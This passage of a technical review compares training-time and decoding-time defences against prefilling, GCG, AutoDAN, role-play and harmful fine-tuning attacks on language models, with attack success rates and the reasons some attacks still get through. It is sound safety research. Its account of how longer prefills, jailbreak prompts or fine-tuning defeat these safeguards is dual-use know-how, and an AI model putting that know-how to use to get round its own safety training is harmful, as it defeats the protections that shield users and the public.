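| Recovery-trained | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |

Recovery training clearly still helps at this length. If the Gemma version followed the original recipe, its training never included a harmful opening of more than 100 tokens, so some of what it learned carries over to openings five times as long. But its refusal rate fell from about 90% at 100 tokens, which suggests that an attacker can often get past the defence by writing a longer opening.

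Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with a much shorter prefill. Its refusal rate was already below 25% with 100 tokens prefilled, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as an example of strong deep alignment. The test does not show whether Anthropic had trained it on anything like recovery examples.

All these rates are probably somewhat too low, because the search for refusal phrases covered only the next 50 tokens. After a 500-token prefill, a model might well finish the current step of a set of instructions before refusing. The same limit applied to both versions of Gemma, so the gap between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

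Recovery training gave Gemma no protection against AutoDAN, which succeeded on 94% of requests to the trained version and 92% of requests to the original. This is consistent with the small changes reported in Course-Correction, but DeRTa nearly eliminated the attack on Llama-3-70B. DeRTa's use of "sorry" as a training target at every position might explain the difference, but the studies used different models and judges, and nobody has compared the methods directly on long prefills.

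Zhang and colleagues also found that the training is easy to undo by accident. They fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful content. After 50 steps, its refusal rate with 100 tokens prefilled had dropped from 90% to 10%.

This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who reported that recovery training made a model more durable, but they measured this on plain requests with no prefill. When they fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose to 23.4%, compared with 2.1% for the recovery-trained version. The two results suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can leave a model's opening refusals largely intact while destroying its ability to refuse later in a response. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with plain requests would miss this.

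Deliberately harmful fine-tuning defeats the method more directly. With 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers to 55.2% in the recovery-trained model, compared with 88.9% in the original model.

### Reinserting the assistant marker

Zhang and colleagues obtained refusals by reinserting the assistant marker. This suggests that a model continues a long harmful response despite detecting the harm, rather than because it no longer detects it.

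At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software adds the marker to a copy of the response so far. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the response. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and the original response continues unchanged.

With this procedure, the original Gemma-2-9B refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time after a 500-token prefill, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% without the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95% at the same prefill length.

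Shallow alignment offers a simple explanation, since the marker makes the model behave as if a new turn were starting. The context now includes the harmful text as well as the request, so it contains more evidence of harm than it did at the real start.

Zhang and colleagues trained the probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state at the marker, on one collection of conversations and tested it on others. With 500 tokens prefilled, it flagged at least 99.7% of Gemma's harmful responses on each of the four benchmarks. As responses grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the marker but harder at the last ordinary token. Inserting a line break instead of the marker gave a much weaker signal, so not just any interruption produces the effect.

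A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so a probe alone would not show that the model recognises harm. The refusals after reinsertion are better evidence because they show the model acting on that information. In a DeepSeek model that refused less reliably after reinsertion, the probe still detected nearly all the harmful responses. That model apparently has the relevant information but often fails to act on it, even with the marker present.

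The information also remained after fine-tuning had removed most of the behaviour. Only 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning wiped out most of the refusals that recovery training had added, but after 1,000 steps the probe still detected over 99% of Gemma's harmful responses at 100 tokens.

This procedure is not trained course reversal, because the model's weights stay the same and software outside the model controls when the marker is inserted and what happens with the result. It works only where a provider runs the model, since someone who has the weights can leave it out. Even then, the user may see some harmful text before the next check. The experiment is still encouraging for developers of trained reversal, because a model may already recognise harm late in a response and need training only to act on it.

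### The incomplete-learning explanation

Safety training has little effect on the later parts of a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, attributes this to position, since early tokens receive more of the training signal. Late tokens also depend on a longer context, which Bach and colleagues argue dilutes the signal further. When an early token departs from the intended safe behavior, it influences everything after it, and the model has learned too little at later positions to correct course.

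To locate the gaps, they look for what they call base-favored tokens. At position $t$ these are the tokens in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{ v \in \mathcal{V} : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \}.$$

In Llama 3 models, the count of such tokens was about 45 at the first few positions of harmful responses and 35 from the fifteenth position onwards. For harmless responses, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves.

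These counts are weak evidence for the explanation. Probabilities must add up to one, so if safety training lowers some, it has to raise others. Base-favored tokens therefore appear wherever, and only where, the two models differ. The count is also higher at early positions, where the training supposedly worked best. Bach and colleagues attribute this to competition between the base model's habits and the new ones.

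Their intervention is more convincing. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a response, they ran the base model alongside it and lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed within one or two points. Pushing the model away from its base at every position evidently blocks short prefills.

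Running two models at once is expensive, so Bach and colleagues built the same push into training. The model learns to imitate an artificial teacher whose logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities, are

$$\ell_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,\ell_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,\ell_{\text{base}}.$$

This amplifies the changes that safety training had already made. In harmful contexts, a penalty also shrinks the logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned model. Unlike training on recovery examples, the method never trains the model on text that switches from harmful content to a refusal.

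Bach and colleagues trained on the 330 harmful requests of HEx-PHI and tested prefilling on AdvBench:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The improvement is large in every case, but prefilling still succeeds on nearly half of requests to Qwen-2.5. After training, Qwen-3 also discussed safety before giving a safe answer in 196 of 384 responses, up from nine.

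On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues compared their method with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples and found that the two performed almost equally well. Prefilling succeeded 0.5% of the time against their method and 0.8% against recovery examples. GCG succeeded 0.4% and 1.6% of the time, respectively, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Llama-2 was the easiest of the four models to protect, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method would do better on the others.

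The remedy's success also doesn't establish why later positions lag behind. The penalty and the teacher push the model away from its base whether the cause is position, as Bach and colleagues think, or the predictability of late refusal tokens, as Lyu and colleagues think. DeRTa fits the second account fairly well, because a base model would rarely write "sorry" in the middle of harmful instructions, so the model has a surprising token to learn from at every position. In one test of models trained with this target, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word after the thirtieth token. Separating the two accounts would require an experiment that varies a token's position while keeping its predictability fixed.

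### Examples in the prompt

A provider can also demonstrate course reversal without training, using examples in the prompt. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, gave models sample conversations in which the answer starts to comply and then turns to a refusal with a word such as "however". Against six-token prefills on AdvBench, this cut the ASR from 90.4% to 4.6% for Vicuna-13B and from 73.1% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but Mistral-7B remained vulnerable at 60.8%. Examples that refused from the first word barely helped Vicuna-13B and made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable, so the defense seems to depend on the turn in the middle.

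The protection weakened when an attacker combined the prefill with a jailbreak prompt. On a second benchmark, this raised the attack success rate for Vicuna-7B from 12% to between 56% and 68%. The examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless questions, and larger models were no better. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with DeRTa, but reduced it by adding harmless borderline questions to the training data.

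## Reset tokens under prefilling and standard jailbreaks

When a model refuses partway through a response, the user can still read the harmful text before the refusal. A reset token lets the provider withdraw that text. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, a different team from the one behind *Any-Depth Alignment*, published the method in September 2024. Their models nearly always recovered from a short harmful prefill but did much worse against jailbreak prompts.

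### How the training works

The researchers started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B because the developers' chat versions already had extensive safety training, which would have made it hard to measure what resets add. They also trained baseline models on the same data without the reset token.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. For a request $x$ with a harmful response $h$ and a safe response $r$, it minimises

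$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reset}, r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

The first term uses Qi and colleagues' recovery examples with a reset token added. The model learns to emit this token after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response, and then to write the safe response. As in the original recovery examples, the harmful opening is only context. The second term trains the model on the safe response in the ordinary way.

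Zhang and colleagues chose $k$ by cutting the harmful response at random points until Llama Guard 2 classified the part before the cut as unsafe. Cutting too early leaves nothing harmful for the model to react to, while cutting too late teaches it to generate unnecessary tokens before resetting.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the algorithm used in *Course-Correction*, with two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, which teaches the model to reset, both responses begin with the same harmful opening. The preferred response resets and answers safely, while the other continues the harmful answer. In the second kind, which discourages needless resets, both responses begin safely. The preferred response continues without resetting, while the other resets and then turns harmful.

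As in *Course-Correction*, the shared opening cancels out of the loss. For the first kind of pair, the loss falls as resetting becomes more likely relative to continuing.

Only about a tenth of the training data concerned safety (1,367 pairs, compared with 12,260 general ones). In early experiments, an even split between the two made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

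Suppose the bookshop assistant has this training and writes, "The murderer turns out to be the", then resets and apologises. The customer receives only the apology. This works only if the provider delays the response, because a customer who watched it appear word by word would see the first part before the software could discard it. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) also points out that discarding the whole response makes little sense when one sentence in several pages is harmful. Later methods remove only the harmful part.

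### Why resets were rare until preference training

Zhang and colleagues first sent the models 1,033 harmful requests without any attack:

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Reset rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, baseline after both stages | 5.2% | n/a |
| Llama, resets, fine-tuning only | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, resets, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma, baseline after both stages | 10.8% | n/a |
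| Gemma, resets, fine-tuning only | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, resets, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% |

After fine-tuning alone, Llama gave about 50 harmful responses but reset only about twice. The same model reset 66.7% of the time when an attacker prefilled a harmful opening, so it had learned something about resetting, but it rarely reset in responses it had begun itself.

The difference between the two losses may explain this, though the researchers did not test it. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a reset after harmful text, but in these tests the software always picked the most probable next token. A reset token with a probability of 40% would never appear if the next token of the harmful continuation had 50%. Preference training compares resetting with continuing from the same point, so it keeps raising the probability of resetting relative to continuing until the reset is more likely.

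The training also made the models reset too often. The two fully trained models reset in about half or more of their responses, far more often than the baselines gave harmful responses. In one published example, Llama refused a request, reset, and refused again. The preference pairs may have encouraged this, because the pairs meant to discourage needless resets always had harmful text after the reset. The model could learn from these pairs to avoid the harmful text without learning that the reset was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would have addressed this, in which a needless reset is followed by another safe response, but they did not try it.

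Needless resets slow the response but don't make it less safe. On the harmful requests, users waited an average of one second longer for the first usable word, and the system delivered about 12% less usable text per second. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, and they scored close to the baselines on a general test of helpfulness.

Providers can make resets rarer by lowering the score that the model gives the reset token. A small reduction recovered most of the lost speed with little loss of safety, but the largest one tested doubled Llama's rate of harmful responses. A user who could change this setting could weaken the defence, so the token has to be privileged.

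### Asking again

The simplest way to attack a model is to send the same request several times. This only helps if the responses vary, so this test sampled each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling alone raised the baseline rate of harmful responses from 5.2% to 14.4% for Llama and from 10.8% to 25.2% for Gemma. The reset models' rates changed much less, reaching 2.8% and 7.6%.

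Over ten tries, the share of requests with at least one harmful response was:

| Model | Baseline | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | over 80% | 39% |

The reset models' relative advantage shrank as the number of tries increased. The Llama baseline was about five times as likely as the reset model to give a harmful response on one try, and about four times as likely over ten. For Gemma, the ratio fell from 3.3 to well under three. Zhang and colleagues describe the reset models as asymptotically safer because their rate of harmful responses grows more slowly with the number of tries.

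A provider could also use repeated sampling as a defense, by generating two responses and returning the safer one. Even with this procedure, the baselines were less safe than the reset models were with a single response. However, a patient user without special access or skill could still get a harmful answer from the Llama reset model on about one request in six.

### Prefilling, GCG and AutoDAN

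For the prefilling attack, Zhang and colleagues started each response with a simple agreeable opening. GCG and AutoDAN take much more computation, so they ran these on a random sample of 200 requests, for up to 500 and 100 optimisation steps respectively. None of the three attacks tries to stop the model from resetting. The table compares the ASR on the baselines and on the fully trained reset models:

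| Model and attack | Baseline ASR | ASR with resets | Reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama, GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama, AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma, prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma, GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Prefilling is the attack that most resembles the training. The model receives an ordinary harmful request followed by the start of a harmful response, which is the situation in which it learned to reset. The fine-tuning stage alone cut prefilling's success rate from 85.6% to 25.2% on Llama and from 53.3% to 22.7% on Gemma.

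The test used an easy kind of prefill, though. The reset models might do worse against the more specific openings in the FAR.AI study or the much longer ones in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

GCG succeeded more often than prefilling on both reset models. This is surprising because GCG can fail to produce the agreeable opening that prefilling inserts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gibberish suffix puts the model in a state so unlike its training that it becomes less safe in general. Consistent with this idea, the models with only the fine-tuning stage reset in at most 4% of responses under GCG and 7% under AutoDAN, compared with more than half under prefilling.

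AutoDAN was the most successful of the three attacks against both reset models. Its prompts run to hundreds of words, and the training data contained nothing similar. Resets still helped more against it than recovery training or *Course-Correction* had. They helped less than DeRTa, but DeRTa's result came from a model almost nine times as large and was scored by a different judge.

### Failures that came after a reset

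Under AutoDAN, Llama reset in 84.5% of responses, yet the attack succeeded on 37.0% of requests. These rates add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of responses must have been harmful even after a reset.

Let $A$ be the event that the attack succeeds and $R$ the event that the model resets. The attack cannot succeed without a reset more often than responses without a reset occur, so

$$P(A \cap R) \;\ge\; P(A) - P(\text{not } R) = \text{ASR} - (1 - \text{reset rate}).$$

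AutoDAN succeeded against Llama on 74 of the 200 requests (37.0%), and the model failed to reset on 31 (15.5%). Even if the attack succeeded on all 31, at least 43 harmful responses (21.5% of requests) came after a reset.

The calculation requires both rates to come from the same responses. Zhang and colleagues do not state this outright, but they define the reset rate as the share of generations in which the model resets, and they report it beside each success rate. All their GCG and AutoDAN figures are also multiples of 0.5%, as expected if the model gave one response to each of 200 requests.

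At least 43 of Llama's 169 resets under AutoDAN, or about a quarter, were therefore followed by a harmful response. Zhang and colleagues had reported that responses after a reset were almost always safe, and concluded that a single reset was enough. That does not hold for Llama under AutoDAN, though it may hold for requests without an attack.

Under prefilling, the same calculation gives at least 1.5 points on Llama and 4.3 on Gemma. The total success rate also sets an upper limit, so no more than 2.6% of Llama's resets under prefilling led to a harmful response.

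The results probably differ because a reset discards the response but not the prompt. When an attacker only prefills an opening, the model starts again with a plain harmful request, which it would nearly always refuse anyway. With AutoDAN, it starts again with the same jailbreak prompt that produced the first harmful response. The discarded text also stays in the model's context, where it could serve as a warning or as an example to follow, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

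### Returning a fixed refusal instead

A provider can avoid harmful replacements by ignoring whatever the model writes after a reset and returning a standard refusal. Zhang and colleagues mention this option in a footnote but did not test it. Their figures still limit what it could achieve, because only responses without a reset could then be harmful:

| Model and attack | ASR as measured | ASR with a fixed refusal |
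|---|---|---|
| Llama, prefilling | 2.6% | at most 1.1% |
| Llama, GCG | 16.5% | at most 16.5% |
| Llama, AutoDAN | 37.0% | at most 15.5% |
| Gemma, prefilling | 11.6% | at most 7.3% |
| Gemma, GCG | 32.0% | at most 32.0% |
| Gemma, AutoDAN | 60.0% | between 36.5% and 60.0% |

For Llama, a fixed refusal would more than halve AutoDAN's success rate. The published figures do not show whether it would lower GCG's success rate, because there were enough attacks in which the model did not reset to account for every success.

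With AutoDAN, Gemma reset in only 23.5% of responses. Even if all of those ended in a harmful answer, the attack must also have succeeded without a reset on at least 36.5% of requests, and a better replacement cannot fix those cases. Llama, by contrast, usually emitted the token but often complied anyway. This difference cannot be seen from the ASRs alone.

The fixed refusal would probably do little harm on ordinary requests, where the models almost never reset. It could be more of a nuisance for innocent questions with alarming wording, which a model refused much more often after DeRTa training. Zhang and colleagues did not test such questions. With their method, a needless reset only delays the answer, but with a fixed refusal the user would get no answer. An attacker would also have a simpler goal, because keeping the model from ever emitting the reset token would be enough to avoid the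 fixed refusal, and they built a separate attack to do that.

### How reliable the figures are

The study used Llama Guard 2 to select the safety data, choose where to cut the harmful responses, and judge the results. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, the training would not teach the model to reset there, and the tests would not count the resulting responses as harmful. The baselines were trained on the same filtered data, which makes the comparison fairer, but only the reset models were trained on the cuts chosen with the classifier.

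Studies of related classifiers suggest that the figures could also be too high. *HarmBench* (2024) found that the original Llama Guard agreed with human labels 67% of the time on average, compared with 93% for its own classifier. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested the later Llama Guard 3 on 1,040 responses that Llama-2 and Llama-3 gave under GCG. People considered 48 of them harmful, and the classifier missed three of these and flagged 20 that people did not consider harmful.

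*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a harsher conclusion using more than 6,000 human labels. Llama Guard 3 and three other judges did little better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the study is much more informative about false alarms than about missed harm.

False alarms could lower the minimum number of AutoDAN successes on Llama that followed a reset. If 20 of every 65 flagged responses were harmless, as in the GCG test of Llama Guard 3, the 74 successes would shrink to about 51, and at least 20 of those would still have followed a reset. The minimum would fall to zero only if 43 or more of the 74 were false alarms, which remains possible because nobody has measured Llama Guard 2's error rate on responses written after a reset.

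Another limitation is that the models were small, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and far less thoroughly trained than commercial models, using fewer than 14,000 training pairs. Every attack succeeded on more than half of the requests to the baselines. The results therefore show what resets add to light safety training. Resets might add less to a model that already resists most attacks, or work better in a larger model that recognises harm better.

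A second team has tested resets in a harder setting. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, examined an attacker who can fine-tune the model before attacking it, as some providers' fine-tuning services allow. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B to reset, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. They compared it with a model that had ordinary safety training and the same fine-tuning:

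| Attack after fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | Reset training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Prompt asks for an agreeable opening | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| Role play | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| Prompt forbids words used in refusals | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Reset training helped only against plain requests, and under role play the model with resets did much worse. In all of these attacks, the attacker asks for the agreeable opening rather than prefilling it, so the results do not contradict the strong defence against prefilling. They do suggest that a provider who lets customers fine-tune a model cannot count on the resets to survive, just as it cannot count on recovery training.

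Zhang and colleagues concluded that all the models they tested were "far from providing adequate adversarial robustness against jailbreaking". They suggested treating the reset as a classification problem and training the model on attacks directed at it, which they had not done.

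## Harmful text inserted in the middle of a response

A reset discards the whole response, which suits a response that was harmful from its first words. An attacker can instead start the response harmlessly and insert harmful text later. This mid-response insertion, which some papers call middle filling, needs the same access as an opening prefill, because in both cases the attacker writes everything up to the point where the model takes over. The two attacks differ in the text that the model has to continue.

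Suppose a user asks what makes a good leader, and the attacker supplies three sensible paragraphs followed by the start of a sexist remark. The question is harmless, so the model should drop the remark, keep the paragraphs and finish the answer rather than refuse. Recovery examples and reset training don't teach this, because they focus on harmful requests that the model should have refused from the beginning.

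A model can also make this mistake without an attacker, since a long answer gives it many chances to write something offensive. If the last 20 tokens of a 2,000-token answer are offensive, a reset throws away 1,980 good tokens.

### How BSAFE repairs a response

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to replace only the harmful part. (The name is short for "backtracking for safety".) When the model notices a violation, it does the following:

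1. It emits a backtrack token that names the kind of violation, such as toxicity or bias.
2. It copies out the harmful stretch word for word, which identifies the text to remove.
3. It emits a second token, then writes a safe version of the stretch.
4. It continues with the rest of the answer.

Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the harmless opening, $h$ the harmful stretch, $h'$ its replacement and $c$ the rest of the answer. In simplified notation, the training maximises

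$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{backtrack}, h, \text{replace}, h', c \mid x, s, h)\big].$$

As in recovery examples, the $h$ after the bar is only context. The model does learn to copy a stretch of harmful text, but only after a backtrack token.

Each safety policy has its own tokens, so a provider can make one kind of backtracking rarer without affecting the others. For example, a medical researcher might want to see medical advice that the default settings would rewrite. Sel and colleagues assume these tokens are privileged, like the reset token.

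Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, wrote the training data, which consists of 128,000 question-answer pairs. Given a topic, a type of violation and a number of harmful sentences, it wrote a question and an answer that included the harmful sentences and corrected each one. Some of the violations are very mild. In one example the researchers gave the model to imitate, the harmful sentence uses "he" for a good leader, and the correction uses "they".

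### Tests of BSAFE

For the main test, Sel and colleagues constructed 100 cases in which the response starts helpfully and then turns toxic, and had each model continue from there. They also used 300 cases from Harmful HEx-PHI, the set of harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had built. Those answers are harmful from the start, so this second test is closer to an opening prefill. These are the ASRs for instruction-tuned models, which have ordinary chat training, and for models with BSAFE training:

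| Model | 100 cases, instruction-tuned | 100 cases, BSAFE | HEx-PHI, instruction-tuned | HEx-PHI, BSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 6% | 63.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 9% | 61.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 69% | 7% | 77.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 66% | 7% | 71.3% | 6.0% |

These figures are attack success rates, although the paper's table labels them "accuracy", which would make BSAFE's results look very poor. Sel and colleagues describe the lower values as safer, and they list the same Gemma 2 9B figures elsewhere as attack success rates.

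The judge, Gemini 2.0, was instructed to count a response as a success for the attacker if it gave any harmful information, even if it then refused to give more. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but 100 cases are too few to rank the four models. A measured rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%.

Sel and colleagues also compared BSAFE with resetting on Gemma 2 9B. Inserted text succeeded 45% of the time against the reset model, only slightly less than the 52% against the instruction-tuned model. Two problems weaken this as evidence that resets fail late in a response. First, Sel and colleagues attribute the reset method they tested to Qi and colleagues, whose method trains late refusals and has no reset token. Second, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has had no reason to learn that a biased remark about leadership is a violation. The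 45% could therefore be due as much to the unfamiliar kind of harm as to its late position.

### Preserving backtracking during fine-tuning

Even harmless fine-tuning can destroy a model's ability to refuse late in a response, as it did with the recovery-trained Gemma. Sel and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the backtrack tokens to decide where fine-tuning may change the model. A frozen copy of the BSAFE model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, processes each new training example alongside the model being trained. With $P$ as the set of backtrack tokens, the training maximises, at each position $t$,

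$$\alpha_t \sum_{p \in P} \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-\alpha_t) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the experiment, $\alpha_t$ was 1 wherever the frozen copy gave the backtrack tokens a total probability above 1%, and 0 elsewhere. The model learns from the new data as usual where $\alpha_t$ is 0, but where $\alpha_t$ is 1 it learns only to keep backtracking about as likely as before.

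The researchers fine-tuned the BSAFE version of Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful examples for 25 passes. For comparison, they used a method from Qi and colleagues that restrains changes only at the first few tokens. Both methods kept the attack success rate at or below 5.3% without a prefill. With a prefill, the attack succeeded on 80.3% of HEx-PHI cases against the model with protected opening tokens and 7.7% against the model with protected backtracking. On the 100 constructed cases, the rates were 28% and 12%, respectively.

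This is a promising answer to the fragility of course reversal, at least for providers that sell fine-tuning as a service.

### RLBF's delete command

BSAFE barely changed scores on two mathematics benchmarks, but its training data had a flaw that those benchmarks did not reveal. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on such data with a standard instruction-tuned model on chat requests, and a judge preferred the standard model 71.8% of the time. The paper's own method, RLBF, replaces the data and the backtracking format, then adds a stage of reinforcement learning.

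The new data, BSAFE+, starts from good answers written by the model that will be trained on it. A language model then extends part of each answer, with instructions to stay coherent but turn harmful as soon as it plausibly can. The rest of the original answer shows how the response should continue after the violation, so nobody has to write a correction. The model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard one, practically a tie.

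For an answer with a first part $s_1$ and a second part $s_2$, and an injected violation $v$ that is $X$ tokens long, the fine-tuning minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{category}, \text{backtrack by } X, s_2 \mid x, s_1, v).$$

The paper's formula leaves $v$ out of the context. This is probably a mistake, because a model trained that way would learn to backtrack after harmless text.

The model now emits one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, instead of copying the harmful stretch. *SequenceMatch* (2023), an earlier method, taught models to delete one token at a time by inserting random wrong tokens into good text, each followed by a backspace token.

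Suppose the bookshop assistant has RLBF training, with spoilers as one of its violation categories. A customer asks what a detective novel is about. If every word counts as one token, the raw stream could look like this:

| Position | Raw stream | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The novel is set in a Welsh hotel. | The customer sees it |
| 9–13 | The cook is the murderer. | The software deletes it |
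| 14 | Token for the category "spoiler" | The software hides it |
| 15 | Token for "backtrack by 5" | The software hides it and deletes positions 9–13 |
| 16–19 | A retired judge investigates. | The customer sees it |

The customer reads, "The novel is set in a Welsh hotel. A retired judge investigates." A reset would also have deleted the first sentence. BSAFE would have kept it but used seven tokens for the two markers and the copied spoiler, where RLBF uses two. But RLBF's shorter format depends on the model counting correctly. "Backtrack by 4" would leave a stray "The", and "backtrack by 6" would also delete the word "hotel".

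As with a reset, the software has to delay the display slightly, and the deleted spoiler stays in the model's context. In *CARE* (2025), a separate guard model checks the text as it appears. When it finds a violation, the software also rolls back the model's internal state before the model tries again. This removes the harmful text from the context, but the provider has to run a second model.

Deleting text that an attacker inserted mid-response achieves little by itself, because the attacker already knows what it says. The benefit comes from the safe text that the model writes next.

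### The critic and the rewards

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes complete responses, and a critic, which is another language model, looks for violations. The reward depends on what the critic finds:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no backtracking | +1.0 |
| Violation without backtracking | −1.0 |
| Needed backtracking, followed by a safe, coherent and useful answer | +1.0 |
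| Needed backtracking, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Needless backtracking | −0.5 |

The training also keeps using BSAFE+ examples, so that the model does not drift away from the format it has learned.

These values determine how cautious the model should be. Suppose a passage is a violation with probability $p$, the rest of the response is harmless, and the model succeeds in a fraction $q$ of its repairs. Continuing then earns $1-2p$ on average. Backtracking earns $p(1.2q-0.2) - 0.5(1-p)$, which is more whenever

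$$p > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2q}.$$

A model whose repairs always succeed should backtrack once the probability of a violation exceeds 43%. For a model whose repairs always fail, the threshold is 65%. The rewards therefore favour some needless backtracking by a model that is good at repairs.

A successful repair also receives the same reward as a response that was clean throughout, so training discourages violations only to the extent that repairs sometimes fail. A model that backtracks and then writes something harmful again loses only 0.2, compared with 1.0 if it had not backtracked. This failure was common in the reset version of Llama under AutoDAN.

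All of this relies on the critic. Sel and colleagues tested three versions of its instructions on 100 responses they had written by hand, and its accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.0%. They graded 43 violations as severe, 38 as medium and 19 as minor, so apparently all 100 responses contained violations. If so, the test shows that the critic rarely misses a violation, but it doesn't measure false alarms, which would teach the model to delete harmless text.

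### Results on inserted text and direct requests

Sel and colleagues tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The requests came from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One benchmark had harmful text inserted into the responses, and the other had only harmful questions.

They also tested Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). This method changes the internal representations a model forms while producing harmful text, so that the model can no longer continue that text coherently.

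The table gives the range of ASRs across the five models:

| Training | Inserted harmful text | Direct harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| BSAFE+ (fine-tuning only) | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Both backtracking methods almost eliminated successful insertion attacks, while ordinary reinforcement learning did little to reduce them. RLBF changed the models' scores on four general benchmarks by at most 0.3 points.

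Zou and colleagues, who developed Circuit Breakers, reported better results against opening prefills, whose success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B. The two studies used different requests, so the higher rates for inserted text do not prove that the method is worse at stopping harm that begins mid-response. The original figures may also be too favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found that the method was much less robust against stronger attacks.

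### Why reinforcement learning helped on only one test

Fine-tuning alone had already reduced the ASR on inserted text to between 3% and 6%, so reinforcement learning had little room to improve it. RLBF was slightly better than BSAFE+ on one model and slightly worse on two. Sel and colleagues trained each version only once, so these differences are very weak evidence that either method is better.

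Fine-tuning left much more room for improvement on direct requests than on insertion attacks, probably because the harmful text came from a different source. BSAFE+ teaches a model to react to violations that someone else has put into a good answer, as happens in an insertion attack. When a user asks a harmful question directly, the model writes the harmful text itself, and there may be no good answer to return to. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on such responses.

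The reset experiments fit this explanation, since with fine-tuning alone Llama learned to reset after prefilled openings but rarely did so in its own responses. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Fine-tuning on a fixed collection of corrected solutions made a model better at correcting the kind of mistakes it contained, but worse at correcting the model's own.

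Sel and colleagues propose two other explanations. One is that reinforcement learning teaches the model to avoid harmful text in the first place. This can account for only a small part of the gain, because the ASR on direct requests rose from 1% to 18% when they prevented one of the RLBF models from backtracking. The other is that the delete command is easier to learn than BSAFE's copying and rewriting. But an easier command should also have helped on inserted text, where RLBF had no advantage.

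### How closely the tests resemble the training

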